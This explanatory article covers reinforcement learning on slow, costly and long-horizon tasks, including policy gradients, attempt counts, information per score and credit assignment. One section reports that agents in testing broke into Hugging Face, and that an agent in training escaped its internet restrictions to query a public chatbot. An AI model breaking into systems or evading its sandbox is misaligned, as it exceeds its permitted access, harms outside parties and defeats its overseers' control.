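# Reinforcement learning on slow, costly or long-horizon real-world tasks

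## What does reinforcement learning need, and which tasks fail to supply it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent attempts a task, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to good scores. The agent learns only from the scores of its own attempts, without being shown the correct action. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games better than any human, controllers for robots and, more recently, large language models that solve mathematical problems and write software. In most of these cases, an attempt takes little time and costs little, and the next one can start from the same position. Much of the work people do for a living lacks at least one of these conditions. A medical treatment may take months to show its effect, and a company can't go back and repeat its first year with a different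 strategy.

### The training loop

An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose its next action. An *attempt* (called a "rollout" or "episode" in the technical literature) is one complete run at the task, and its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, and each action is a token, which is a word or part of one. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as two alternating steps. First, the current model makes a batch of attempts at a set of tasks and receives a score for each. Then an update changes the model's weights to make the actions in well-scored attempts more likely, and the updated model makes the next batch.

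The standard formula for the update is the policy gradient. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lightly simplified, it runs:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

- θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which in a language model are its weights.
- J(θ) is the average total reward per attempt under those parameters. Its gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change of θ raises that average fastest.
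- sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action that the agent took there.
- π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes the action likelier.
- Aₜ is the *advantage*: how much better the action turned out than the average for that situation. A positive advantage makes the action likelier, a negative one less likely.
- Σₜ adds up the steps of an attempt, and E[ ] averages over attempts by the current policy.

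Training then moves θ a small step in this direction, and the size of the step is the learning rate.

The derivation shows why reinforcement learning depends on real attempts. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability of each next situation. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the others become zero when the sum is differentiated with respect to θ. The agent can therefore learn without a model of how the world works, but it has to estimate the average E[ ] from real attempts. With few attempts the estimate is noisy, and Lambert adds that the noise is worse where rewards are sparse and most scores are 0 or 1.

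The advantage requires a standard of comparison. The usual choice for language models is group-relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek describes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model attempts the same question several times, and the group's average score is the standard. Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times and only the first program passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes every token in the successful attempt slightly more likely, including false starts, and every token in the failures slightly less likely, even where the reasoning was sound. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change.

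DeepSeek's formula also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which turns them into 1.73 and −0.58. Lambert reports a proposal to drop this division because it inflates the advantages on questions where almost all attempts succeeded or almost all failed. The choice matters most on hard tasks. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. Dropping the division removes a bias, but it also gives less weight to rare successes, which may be the most worth learning from.

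All of this requires several attempts from the same starting point. For a language model, that means sending the same prompt again. Lambert notes that this is less natural for a robot.

An agent that gets only one attempt from each start can instead use a *value function*, or critic, a second learned model that estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. The advantage of an action is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the immediate reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates for the situations before and after the action, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. If a critic rates a half-written program at 0.4 before an edit and 0.6 after it, the edit has an advantage of 0.2 (with γ at 1 and no immediate reward), although nobody has run the final tests yet. Wolfe reports that the developers of the language model GLM-5.2 switched from group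 comparison to a critic for long tasks. Training a critic still requires attempts, because it learns its estimates from them.

Data are *on-policy* if the current policy produced them, and *off-policy* if an older version, another program or a person did. The formula averages over on-policy attempts. Older data can still be used if each action's term is multiplied by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For example, an action counts double if the old policy chose it one time in ten and the new one would choose it one time in five. Ratios far from 1 can produce destructively large updates, so common algorithms clip them, and old attempts become less useful as the policy changes.

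Two other sources of experience can replace real attempts. A *simulator* is a program that imitates the surroundings of a task, so the agent can practise without attempting the real task. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took, and needs no scores. It is equivalent to setting every advantage in the formula above to 1 and averaging over the demonstrator's actions rather than the agent's.

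### Five properties of a task

People use "long-horizon" and "slow" to describe at least five different properties, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

The *duration* of an attempt, from start to end, limits how many attempts can follow one another. If each attempt takes a week, a year allows 52 rounds of learning. Duration doesn't limit how many attempts can run in parallel, provided that copies of the task exist.

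*Price* covers computing, materials, wages and any damage from a bad attempt. It doesn't always rise with duration. A rocket launch lasts minutes and costs millions, while a thermostat can run all winter for little more than the heating bill. For language models, Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* projects 64 attempts per task, each using half a million tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $7.50 per attempt, or $480 per task.

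A task's *horizon* is the number of decisions between its start and the rewarded result. Mechanize projects that a software agent will make half a million decisions in one attempt, if every token counts as a decision. A doctor might adjust a drug dose only six times in a year. A long horizon makes it harder to work out which earlier actions caused a later result, a problem called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the problem's depth (how far back the responsible action lies) from its breadth (how many pathways could have led to the same outcome).

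*Delay* is the wait between an action and the evidence of its effect. It can be long even when the action is quick and costs almost nothing. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of a recommendation system, which must choose an item within milliseconds, although the user's response may take weeks to become clear. The system can make millions of other decisions during the wait, so delay on its own slows learning without making attempts rare.

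The last property is whether the agent can *reset* the situation and try something else from the same point. Software allows this almost perfectly. Wolfe explains that each attempt in a coding task normally gets its own container, a sealed copy of the files and programs involved, so that one agent's edits can't spoil another's work. One team that Wolfe quotes launched 512 containers at every training iteration and crashed the program that managed them. Engineers can solve that problem with better software, but in medical treatment there is no way to return a patient to their condition before the first dose.

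| Task | Duration of an attempt | Price | Decisions | Delay of the result | Reset and repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding exercise | Minutes to hours | A few dollars | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Seconds to minutes, while tests run | Yes, in thousands of identical copies |
| Replicating a research paper (computational) | Hours to days | Mostly computing; higher if the work includes training large models | As many tokens as in coding, or more | Short once the experiments finish | Yes, if the code and data fit in a container |
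| Running a shop for a year | One year | Rent, stock, wages and possible losses | Thousands of orders, prices and replies | Days for a sale, a year for the annual profit | No; customers and competitors change |
| Cooling a building | Continuous; a day is a convenient unit | Energy, and the risk of damage or discomfort | One every few minutes | Minutes to hours | Only roughly; the weather does not repeat |
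| Chemistry experiment | Hours to days | Reagents, equipment and staff time | A handful to dozens | Hours, including analysis | Largely, with fresh material |
| Treating a patient | Weeks to years | High, and errors can injure | A handful to hundreds | Hours to months | No |

The interval for building control comes from a 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. The delay in medicine comes from its 2020 follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues. The price of a coding attempt is based on a projection by Mechanize. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude, and a particular shop or reaction may well fall outside them.

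Replicating a paper and running a shop are both long tasks, but only the replication can be repeated many times from the same starting point. A laboratory with enough computers can run a thousand replications at once and compare them within a week. The chemistry experiment is more like the replication than the shop, since a fresh flask with the same contents is close to a reset, although every repeat uses up material. Cooling a building involves frequent decisions and fairly quick feedback, but there is only one building to learn from.

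### Nine obstacles, four of them about scarcity

The 2019 paper, whose three writers worked at Google and DeepMind, lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations. Four of them bear directly on the supply of attempts:

- **Limited samples.** Most real systems are slow, fragile or expensive to run. There is often only one of each, which rules out the usual practice of collecting data from hundreds or thousands of copies. The agent also has to perform acceptably while it learns, so it cannot explore freely, and its data cover only a small part of what might happen.
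- **Fixed logs.** Sometimes the agent cannot train on the system at all and must begin with records of what an earlier controller or a human operator did. These records may lack the actions that a better policy would take.
- **Real time.** The policy has to answer at the pace of the system, and nobody can speed up a building to collect a year of data overnight.
- **Delays.** Sensors, machinery or rewards may respond late, and in advertising or drug therapy the wait can be months.

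The remaining five problems are large ranges of situations and actions, safety constraints, incomplete observation, unclear or conflicting goals, and operators' wish for explanations. They make a good policy harder to find or harder to accept. Safety constraints are also partly a scarcity problem, because forbidding dangerous actions prevents the system from trying them and collecting data on the results. The paper proposes measuring scarcity by the smallest amount of data a method needs to reach a required level of performance.

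The 2020 follow-up tested the effect of these obstacles by training two leading algorithms of the time on simulated bodies, including a walking humanoid, and adding the obstacles one by one and then in combination. Even mild versions made the agents fail quickly when combined. However, every training run had 30,000 attempts, so the experiments reveal little about what an agent could learn from thirty. They also predate language-model agents, which may need fewer attempts because they start from a pretrained network, whereas the earlier agents usually started from random weights.

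### Checkable results and repeatable attempts

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that reinforcement learning needs two things from a task. A computer must be able to check the result, which discussion of language models has tended to focus on, and the task must be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel against a deterministic simulator that replays the same situation. His example is computer use, the operation of ordinary websites and applications. Whether an agent has ordered the right item is easy to verify, yet by his account progress has been much slower than in coding. A thousand agents can work on a thousand copies of a code repository, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same checkout.

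Companies can build replicas of such sites, though Patel considers the work laborious for now. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can write accurate replicas themselves. AI companies evidently value practice settings highly. Barber and Denain, writing in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

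A replica would not be enough to train a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Each attempt involves dealing with the outside world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out which action made the difference. Patel attributes the difficulty to how inefficiently models learn, since they need far more examples than a person does. He calls the problem a known one, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made much the same point in November 2025. Karpathy wrote that an environment must be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and able to reward each attempt automatically (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

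Computer use is a suggestive case, but Patel gives other reasons for the lag. Pretraining includes less good visual material, and video fills the context window faster. His condition is also stricter than the mathematics requires. The policy gradient averages over chance events, so the world need not be deterministic. Randomness raises the number of attempts needed without making learning impossible, and a critic removes the need for identical starts. A recommendation service never resets a user, yet it can learn from millions of similar users. The tasks at the end of Patel's list are harder because a single business or election campaign provides neither exact copies nor many similar cases. He doubts that practice on replayable tasks will fully make up for this.

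## How many attempts does training take, and what would slow ones cost?

The cost of a training run depends on how many attempts it makes, and the waiting time depends on how many of them must run one after another. For example, if a language model works on 64 tasks at a time and attempts each one 16 times, it makes 1,024 attempts per update and 512,000 over 500 updates.

Suppose the developer has enough computers, and enough copies of every task, to run all 1,024 attempts of an update at once. With one-minute attempts, the run spends 500 minutes, or about 8 hours, waiting for attempts to finish. With 12-hour attempts, it waits 250 days, and with three-month attempts, 125 years.

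| Duration of one attempt | Waiting time with full parallelism | Total working time of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 hours | 8,500 hours (about 1 year) |
| 1 hour | 21 days | 512,000 hours (58 years) |
| 12 hours | 250 days | 6.1 million hours (700 years) |
| 1 week | 9.6 years | 9,800 years |
| 3 months | 125 years | 128,000 years |

Longer attempts don't necessarily cost proportionally more. Mechanize projects a cost of $7.50 for an attempt of half a million tokens. At that price, the run's roughly 512,000 attempts cost $3.8 million, whether each takes an hour or a week. If each attempt also uses up $1,000 of stock or laboratory material, that adds $512 million.

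Parallel attempts shorten the waiting only up to a point. With U updates, N attempts per update, a duration d for each attempt and room for M attempts at once, the waiting time is

U × d × (N / M, rounded up).

If only 128 attempts can run at once, training on 12-hour attempts needs eight batches per update and takes 2,000 days instead of 250. At M = 1,024 the last factor reaches 1, and adding more computers doesn't shorten training any further. Updates have to happen one after another, because each needs attempts by the policy that the previous update produced. Engineers can partly overlap attempts and updates if they accept attempts from a slightly outdated policy.

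A developer could also try making fewer updates with more attempts in each. The noise in the estimated gradient falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts cut it to a tenth. A more precise estimate permits a larger step, but beyond some size a larger step does harm however precise the estimate is, because the gradient gives the best direction only for small changes.

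*GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, compared groups of 32 attempts at the game Snake with groups of 512, allowing 25,600 attempts in each run. The small groups allowed more updates and ended with higher scores at all three difficulty levels (0.824 against 0.585 on the easiest). Both used the same learning rate, however, so the runs with large groups could not take larger steps despite their less noisy gradient estimates. The experiment also fixed the total number of attempts, whereas training on a three-month task with thousands of copies running in parallel is limited by the number of successive rounds. Large groups may then be worthwhile even though they use attempts less efficiently.

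### Published runs

Half a million attempts is ordinary for training language models. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains a model to use a search tool, uses 500 rounds of 1,280 attempts, or 640,000 in all, which is close to the illustrative run. NVIDIA reports about 1.2 million attempts for its model Nemotron 3 Super, spread over 37 datasets. The model's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes training on thousands of GPUs, the processors that run such models.

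Two later NVIDIA papers, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), report a batch size of 8,192 with 16 attempts per sample. If 8,192 is the number of attempts rather than prompts, each batch is eight times as large as in the illustration, and 500 batches would require 4.1 million attempts.

DeepSeek had already passed that number with R1-Zero, a model that it trained on problems with automatically checked answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run used 5.3 million attempts, in 10,400 updates of 512 each, and raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek generated the attempts 8,192 at a time and divided each set among 16 updates. The run therefore had to wait for only 650 successive rounds of attempts, and for slow tasks the number of rounds matters more than the number of updates.

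At the other end of the scale, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots with 384 attempts per round. It ran nine rounds and kept the version from the sixth, chosen by its performance on separate test situations. The table below shows how much waiting three of these runs would have involved if their attempts had been slow.

| Run | Rounds | Attempts | Waiting with 12-hour attempts | Waiting with three-month attempts |
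|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 650 | 5.3 million | 325 days | 163 years |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 500 | 640,000 | 250 days | 125 years |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 6 | 2,304 | 3 days | 18 months |

A company could wait 18 months, but it would still need 384 shops or patients at a time. A run this short can only adjust a model that already succeeds occasionally, because a group of attempts that all fail leaves the policy unchanged.

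### How much information a result carries

Groups with identical scores are common on hard tasks. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, there is an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) that all 16 attempts in a group fail. In the illustrative run, the model would then learn nothing from about 54 of the 64 groups in each update. With 12-hour attempts, the agents would spend more than 5 million of their 6.1 million hours on such groups.

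The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general account of the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured what a model receives from training in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The average information in a pass/fail result depends on the success rate p:

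H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail result is highest at a success rate of 50%, where each attempt provides 1 bit. At 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens about once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, so the model needs about twelve attempts to get as much information as one attempt provides at 50%.

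Pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, provides information at every token. Ord puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token, which is about what it takes to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. He estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training, because the preceding text makes most tokens partly predictable. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he takes to be 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token.

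A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens with a pass/fail score yields at most 0.0001 bits of information per token. An agent on a longer task may produce a million tokens before it is scored, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training. He quotes the technology writer Steve Newman, who says that an agent on month-long projects would get "one bit of learning per month".

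By this count, the 512,000 attempts in the illustrative run provide at most 64 kilobytes of information. Pre-training gets the same amount from about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. If 1% of the attempts succeed, the whole run provides about 5 kilobytes.

Two separate factors lie behind these numbers:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

The bits learned per FLOP (a single arithmetic operation by a computer) equal the samples per FLOP times the bits per sample. A sample is one attempt in reinforcement learning or one token in pre-training. Longer tasks reduce the samples per FLOP, and harder tasks reduce the bits per sample. If a task requires a million tokens, an attempt yields 1 bit at 50% success, while pre-training gets about 3 million bits from the same number of tokens. At 1% success, pre-training gets 37 million times as many bits as reinforcement learning.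 For slow tasks, the same equation works with days or dollars instead of FLOPs. One agent making four three-month attempts a year receives at most 4 bits a year at 50% success, and 0.3 bits at 1%.

Developers can raise the second factor by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) makes a few pilot attempts at each mathematics problem, then skips the problem if more than 75% of them succeed and postpones it if fewer than 12.5% do. An attempt at a problem with a success rate between those limits gives at least 0.54 bits of information. Pilot attempts take little time in mathematics, but a pilot for a three-month project takes three months.

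Ord warns that the count is only an upper bound on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A graded score can also carry more than one bit. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are more useful than others, because whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is rarely important.

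The correct-or-incorrect scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts carried at most 0.67 megabytes of information, yet the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose fivefold. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned most of the mathematics in pre-training and only had to learn from the scores which of its existing methods to prefer. Training on a slow task would benefit in the same way if the model already knew most of what the task requires.

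The count also includes only the information in the score. An agent that runs a shop for three months sees thousands of sales figures and customer replies, and a method that learned to predict them would receive far more than one bit. A policy gradient with a single final score does not train the agent to predict them.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning has succeeded despite the poor ratio because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. For example, the program that played Go better than any human could not play noughts and crosses. If he is right, a model that gets little information from training improves less at tasks it wasn't trained on. That would be a particular problem for slow tasks, because developers who can train on only a few of them need the skill to carry over to the rest.

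A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), examines how much models improve with more computing. In two charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundred times more computing for reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%. A hundred times more computing at the time of use, which lets the model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computing for training. Ord found a similar slope in OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3.

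Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence was thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes were estimated from only a few points. A better training algorithm can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as the group-relative method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI added that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

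This reply weakens the case for the figure of 10,000, but it does not address the information argument, which depends on the length and difficulty of tasks rather than on OpenAI's charts. Cheaper computing also does little to speed up tasks that are slow for other reasons. For example, a year-long trial of a shop would still take a year if running the model cost a tenth as much.

### Effective horizon length

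In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra included slow feedback in a forecast of how much computing it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Her *effective horizon length* is the amount of experience a model must process to find out whether a change has made it better or worse. The unit is seconds of the model's own experience ("subjective seconds"), so the term does not mean the number of decisions in a task. In simplified form, the model multiplies three quantities:

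training computing = F × H × D

Cotra's estimate of training compute multiplies F, the computing the model uses per subjective second, by H, the effective horizon length, and D, the number of pieces of feedback, which grows with the size of the model. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, recalled her median estimate as about 10³⁵ operations and split it into roughly 10¹⁶ × 10⁵ × 10¹⁴. A horizon of 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, makes the estimate 100,000 times larger than it would be with feedback every second. The post itself puts the horizon of running a company at up to 100 million times that of balancing a pole on one's hand.

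Theory gives the multiplier some support, because gradient estimates get noisier as the horizon grows, and noisier estimates require more attempts. Only controlled experiments can show how many more.

The post's main objection is that not all the training has to be on the long task. A model can learn most of what it needs from other material (transfer) or from a series of progressively harder tasks (a curriculum), then make only a few long attempts at the end. Language models are already trained this way, with feedback at every token during pre-training and reinforcement learning afterwards. Similarly, someone learning to run a company gets most of their feedback from meetings and sales, long before the annual accounts.

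Training on short tasks first can cut the estimate by a factor of nearly 100,000. If the model gets its 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback from one-second tasks and then makes a million attempts at 28-hour ones, the first phase takes 10³⁰ operations and the second adds only 10²⁷, or 0.1%. But the million attempts are an assumption, and the right number can't be derived from the formula. The post tentatively concludes that effective horizon length is too hard to measure for use in quantitative forecasts. Even if the objection is right about computing, each long attempt still takes 28 hours, and 500 successive rounds would last 19 months.

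### Harm as a cost of real contact

Large numbers of attempts also make rare accidents likely. If one attempt in 100,000 causes serious damage, a run of 512,000 attempts would cause an average of about five such accidents. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one accident is still 40%. A simulator confines the damage, but an agent practising on real websites or customers can harm people who have no part in the training.

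In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for its investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. The lower figure is about what the whole illustrative run would cost at $7.50 per attempt. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered.

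The second incident happened during reinforcement learning on 20 September, when an agent was practising a search task in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the live internet. The agent found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with their evaluation and use with tools.

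OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the reward already penalised this behaviour correctly. A penalty comes only after the act, so it can make the model less likely to repeat the act but cannot undo the contact. Abandoning a run loses far more time when attempts are slow. A developer can repeat the lost work overnight if attempts take one minute, but repeating it with 12-hour attempts might take most of a year.

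OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without reaching live sites. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, and that it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it. Stored pages suit search tasks, because the answer is already in the text, but they are of little use for learning to negotiate with a supplier, whose replies depend on what the agent writes.

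By late November, Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI said its new safety requirements might delay releases. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

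## Does a longer task also need more attempts?

The waiting times in the previous section grew because each attempt took longer, while the number of attempts stayed the same. A task with a long horizon, meaning many decisions before its result, may also need more attempts. Running a shop for a year has both a long horizon and a long duration, so any extra attempts would multiply an already long wait.

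### How small errors compound

If a task succeeds only when every step goes right, and the agent gets each step right independently with probability q, a task of T steps succeeds with probability qᵀ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. A model learns from group-relative training only when a group of attempts is mixed, with both a success and a failure. The table shows how quickly mixed groups become rare at 99% reliability as tasks get longer.

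| Steps | Success rate | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Group size for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 55% | 32 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10% | 244 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% | 37,000 |

A task with ten times as many steps therefore needs more than 9,000 times as many attempts. *h1* (2025) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of multi-step reasoning. If the agent trains on full-length tasks and receives only a final score, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the number of steps. The improvement from each update also shrinks exponentially, even without noise.

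Compounding also magnifies small improvements, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out for language models. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. This is one reason developers train on short problems before long ones.

The calculation assumes that every mistake makes the task fail. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes 37% of thousand-step tasks instead of 0.004%. Coding agents can do this by running tests as they go. Also, not every token counts as a step, because a coding agent could have worded most of its output differently without harm. The exponential law therefore applies to tasks with many decisions that can go wrong and few chances to recover.

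### Noise from decisions that did not matter

Long horizons make the policy gradient estimate noisier even when successes are common. The gradient adds up one term for each step, and with a single final score, every term is multiplied by the same advantage. If only one decision in an attempt affected the result, the terms for the other decisions would average to zero over many attempts, but they would still add noise to the estimate from any single attempt.

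If these terms are roughly uncorrelated, their variances add, so the total variance and the number of attempts needed to average it out both grow in proportion to the number of steps. Finding one decisive choice among 1,000 therefore takes about 100 times as many attempts as finding it among 10. This linear growth is much slower than the exponential growth from compounding errors. A good critic reduces the number of attempts needed by giving irrelevant decisions an advantage close to zero.

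Real tasks need not follow the linear rule exactly, and no single multiplier based on the horizon covers every case. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that the variance also depends on how the terms for different actions are correlated, on the standard of comparison and on which trajectories the policy produces.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect in a deliberately simple task. A small network saw a random handwritten digit at each step, named it, and immediately received 1 if it was right and 0 if not. The digits had nothing to do with one another, so the correct way to assign credit was obvious. The researchers then made it artificially hard by crediting each reward to all earlier actions as well, with weights that faded at the discount rate γ. They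 set

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

for horizons h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each action gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992 and hundreds of unrelated rewards blur the credit. They showed that the variance of the gradient in such a task is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task, Π is the noise from misassigned credit, and neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 at h = 1 and about 254 at h = 256. A larger batch can compensate for the extra variance, so the data requirement should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

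The measurements broadly agreed. The number of steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with the horizon h, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as h grew. The researchers suspect their training settings caused this.

However, Hilton and colleagues counted individual steps, not attempts. If an attempt has h steps with a reward at each, doubling h doubles both the total steps needed and the steps per attempt, so the number of attempts hardly changes. Their result therefore supports something close to Cotra's multiplier, in which longer tasks need more training because each piece of feedback takes more experience. It gives no reason to expect more attempts when every step has its own reward. Most long tasks for language-model agents have one score at the end, and the researchers did not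 study how hard it is to find a first success.

### Why theory can find little dependence on length

A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade proved that the number of attempts an agent needs in the worst case does not have to grow in proportion to the horizon, or to any power of it. The guarantees for all previously known methods worsened as some power of the horizon, and many had suspected that this was unavoidable.

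Two assumptions matter here. First, the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and 1 regardless of its length, so a longer task does not have more reward at stake. Second, the task has few enough distinct situations to list in a table. With 20 situations and four actions in each, for example, there are 80 combinations to learn about. An attempt of 1,000 steps tries each combination about 12 times on average, so a longer attempt gives more information about the same combinations.

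A pass-or-fail score satisfies the theorem's assumption about reward, but language-model agents exceed its limit on the number of situations. An agent's situation is all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. An agent almost never sees the same text twice, so it has to generalize from similar situations, which the theorem does not cover. In addition, an ordinary policy gradient learns from the single final score of each attempt, however long, instead of building a table of what each action leads to.

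A long task can also be easy if the agent doesn't have to look far ahead to choose each action. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures difficulty by roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to pick the right next action, if it judges everything beyond that point by acting at random. (Cotra uses a similar term for something else.) A maze with signs at every corner may take a thousand moves but require looking only one step ahead. This measure predicted the performance of learning algorithms well, but computing it requires a complete table of the task, which nobody has for a business or a code repository.

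### Experiments that change only the length

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell whether their length causes poor results. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks with the same rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution takes. In Sudoku, for example, they could leave more cells empty. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, according to *horizon length*, labindex's catalogue entry on the study.

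Length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both mechanisms above, in which the agent finds fewer successes to learn from and cannot tell which of its actions caused a failure. They then shortened the horizon without changing the puzzle. One method let the agent take larger actions, such as filling several cells in a turn. The other rewarded subgoals, such as completing one of the nine blocks. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these changes made training more stable and improved results in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

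Larger actions make success more likely only if they reduce the number of chances for error. An agent that fills a puzzle's 45 empty cells with 99% accuracy per cell completes 64% of puzzles. If it fills three cells per turn at the same accuracy, it takes only 15 turns but still completes 64%. Larger actions would raise that rate if errors occurred per turn rather than per cell, for instance if the agent sometimes misread the board after an update. Even when the rate stays the same, they can still help training, because the mistake behind a failure is then among 15 decisions instead of 45.

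Models trained on shortened horizons also did better on puzzles longer than those they had trained on. In one example from WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. The summary adds that this skill did not extend to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much weaker transfer with the same small model. After learning from correct examples of four-step workflows, the model completed every four-step test, 25% of eight-step tests and no 16-step tests. When given a correct record of the earlier steps, it chose the right action after the fourth step 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% of the time in 16-step ones. Multiplying those rates over the extra steps gives a success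 rate of 22% for eight-step workflows and 0.03% for 16-step ones, close to the observed results. Compounding errors therefore explain most of the failure, but their effect was so large because the model was less accurate at each unfamiliar step. This does not contradict the Sudoku result, because Sudoku's rules are the same for every cell, while the workflows accumulated more material as they went on, and this experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

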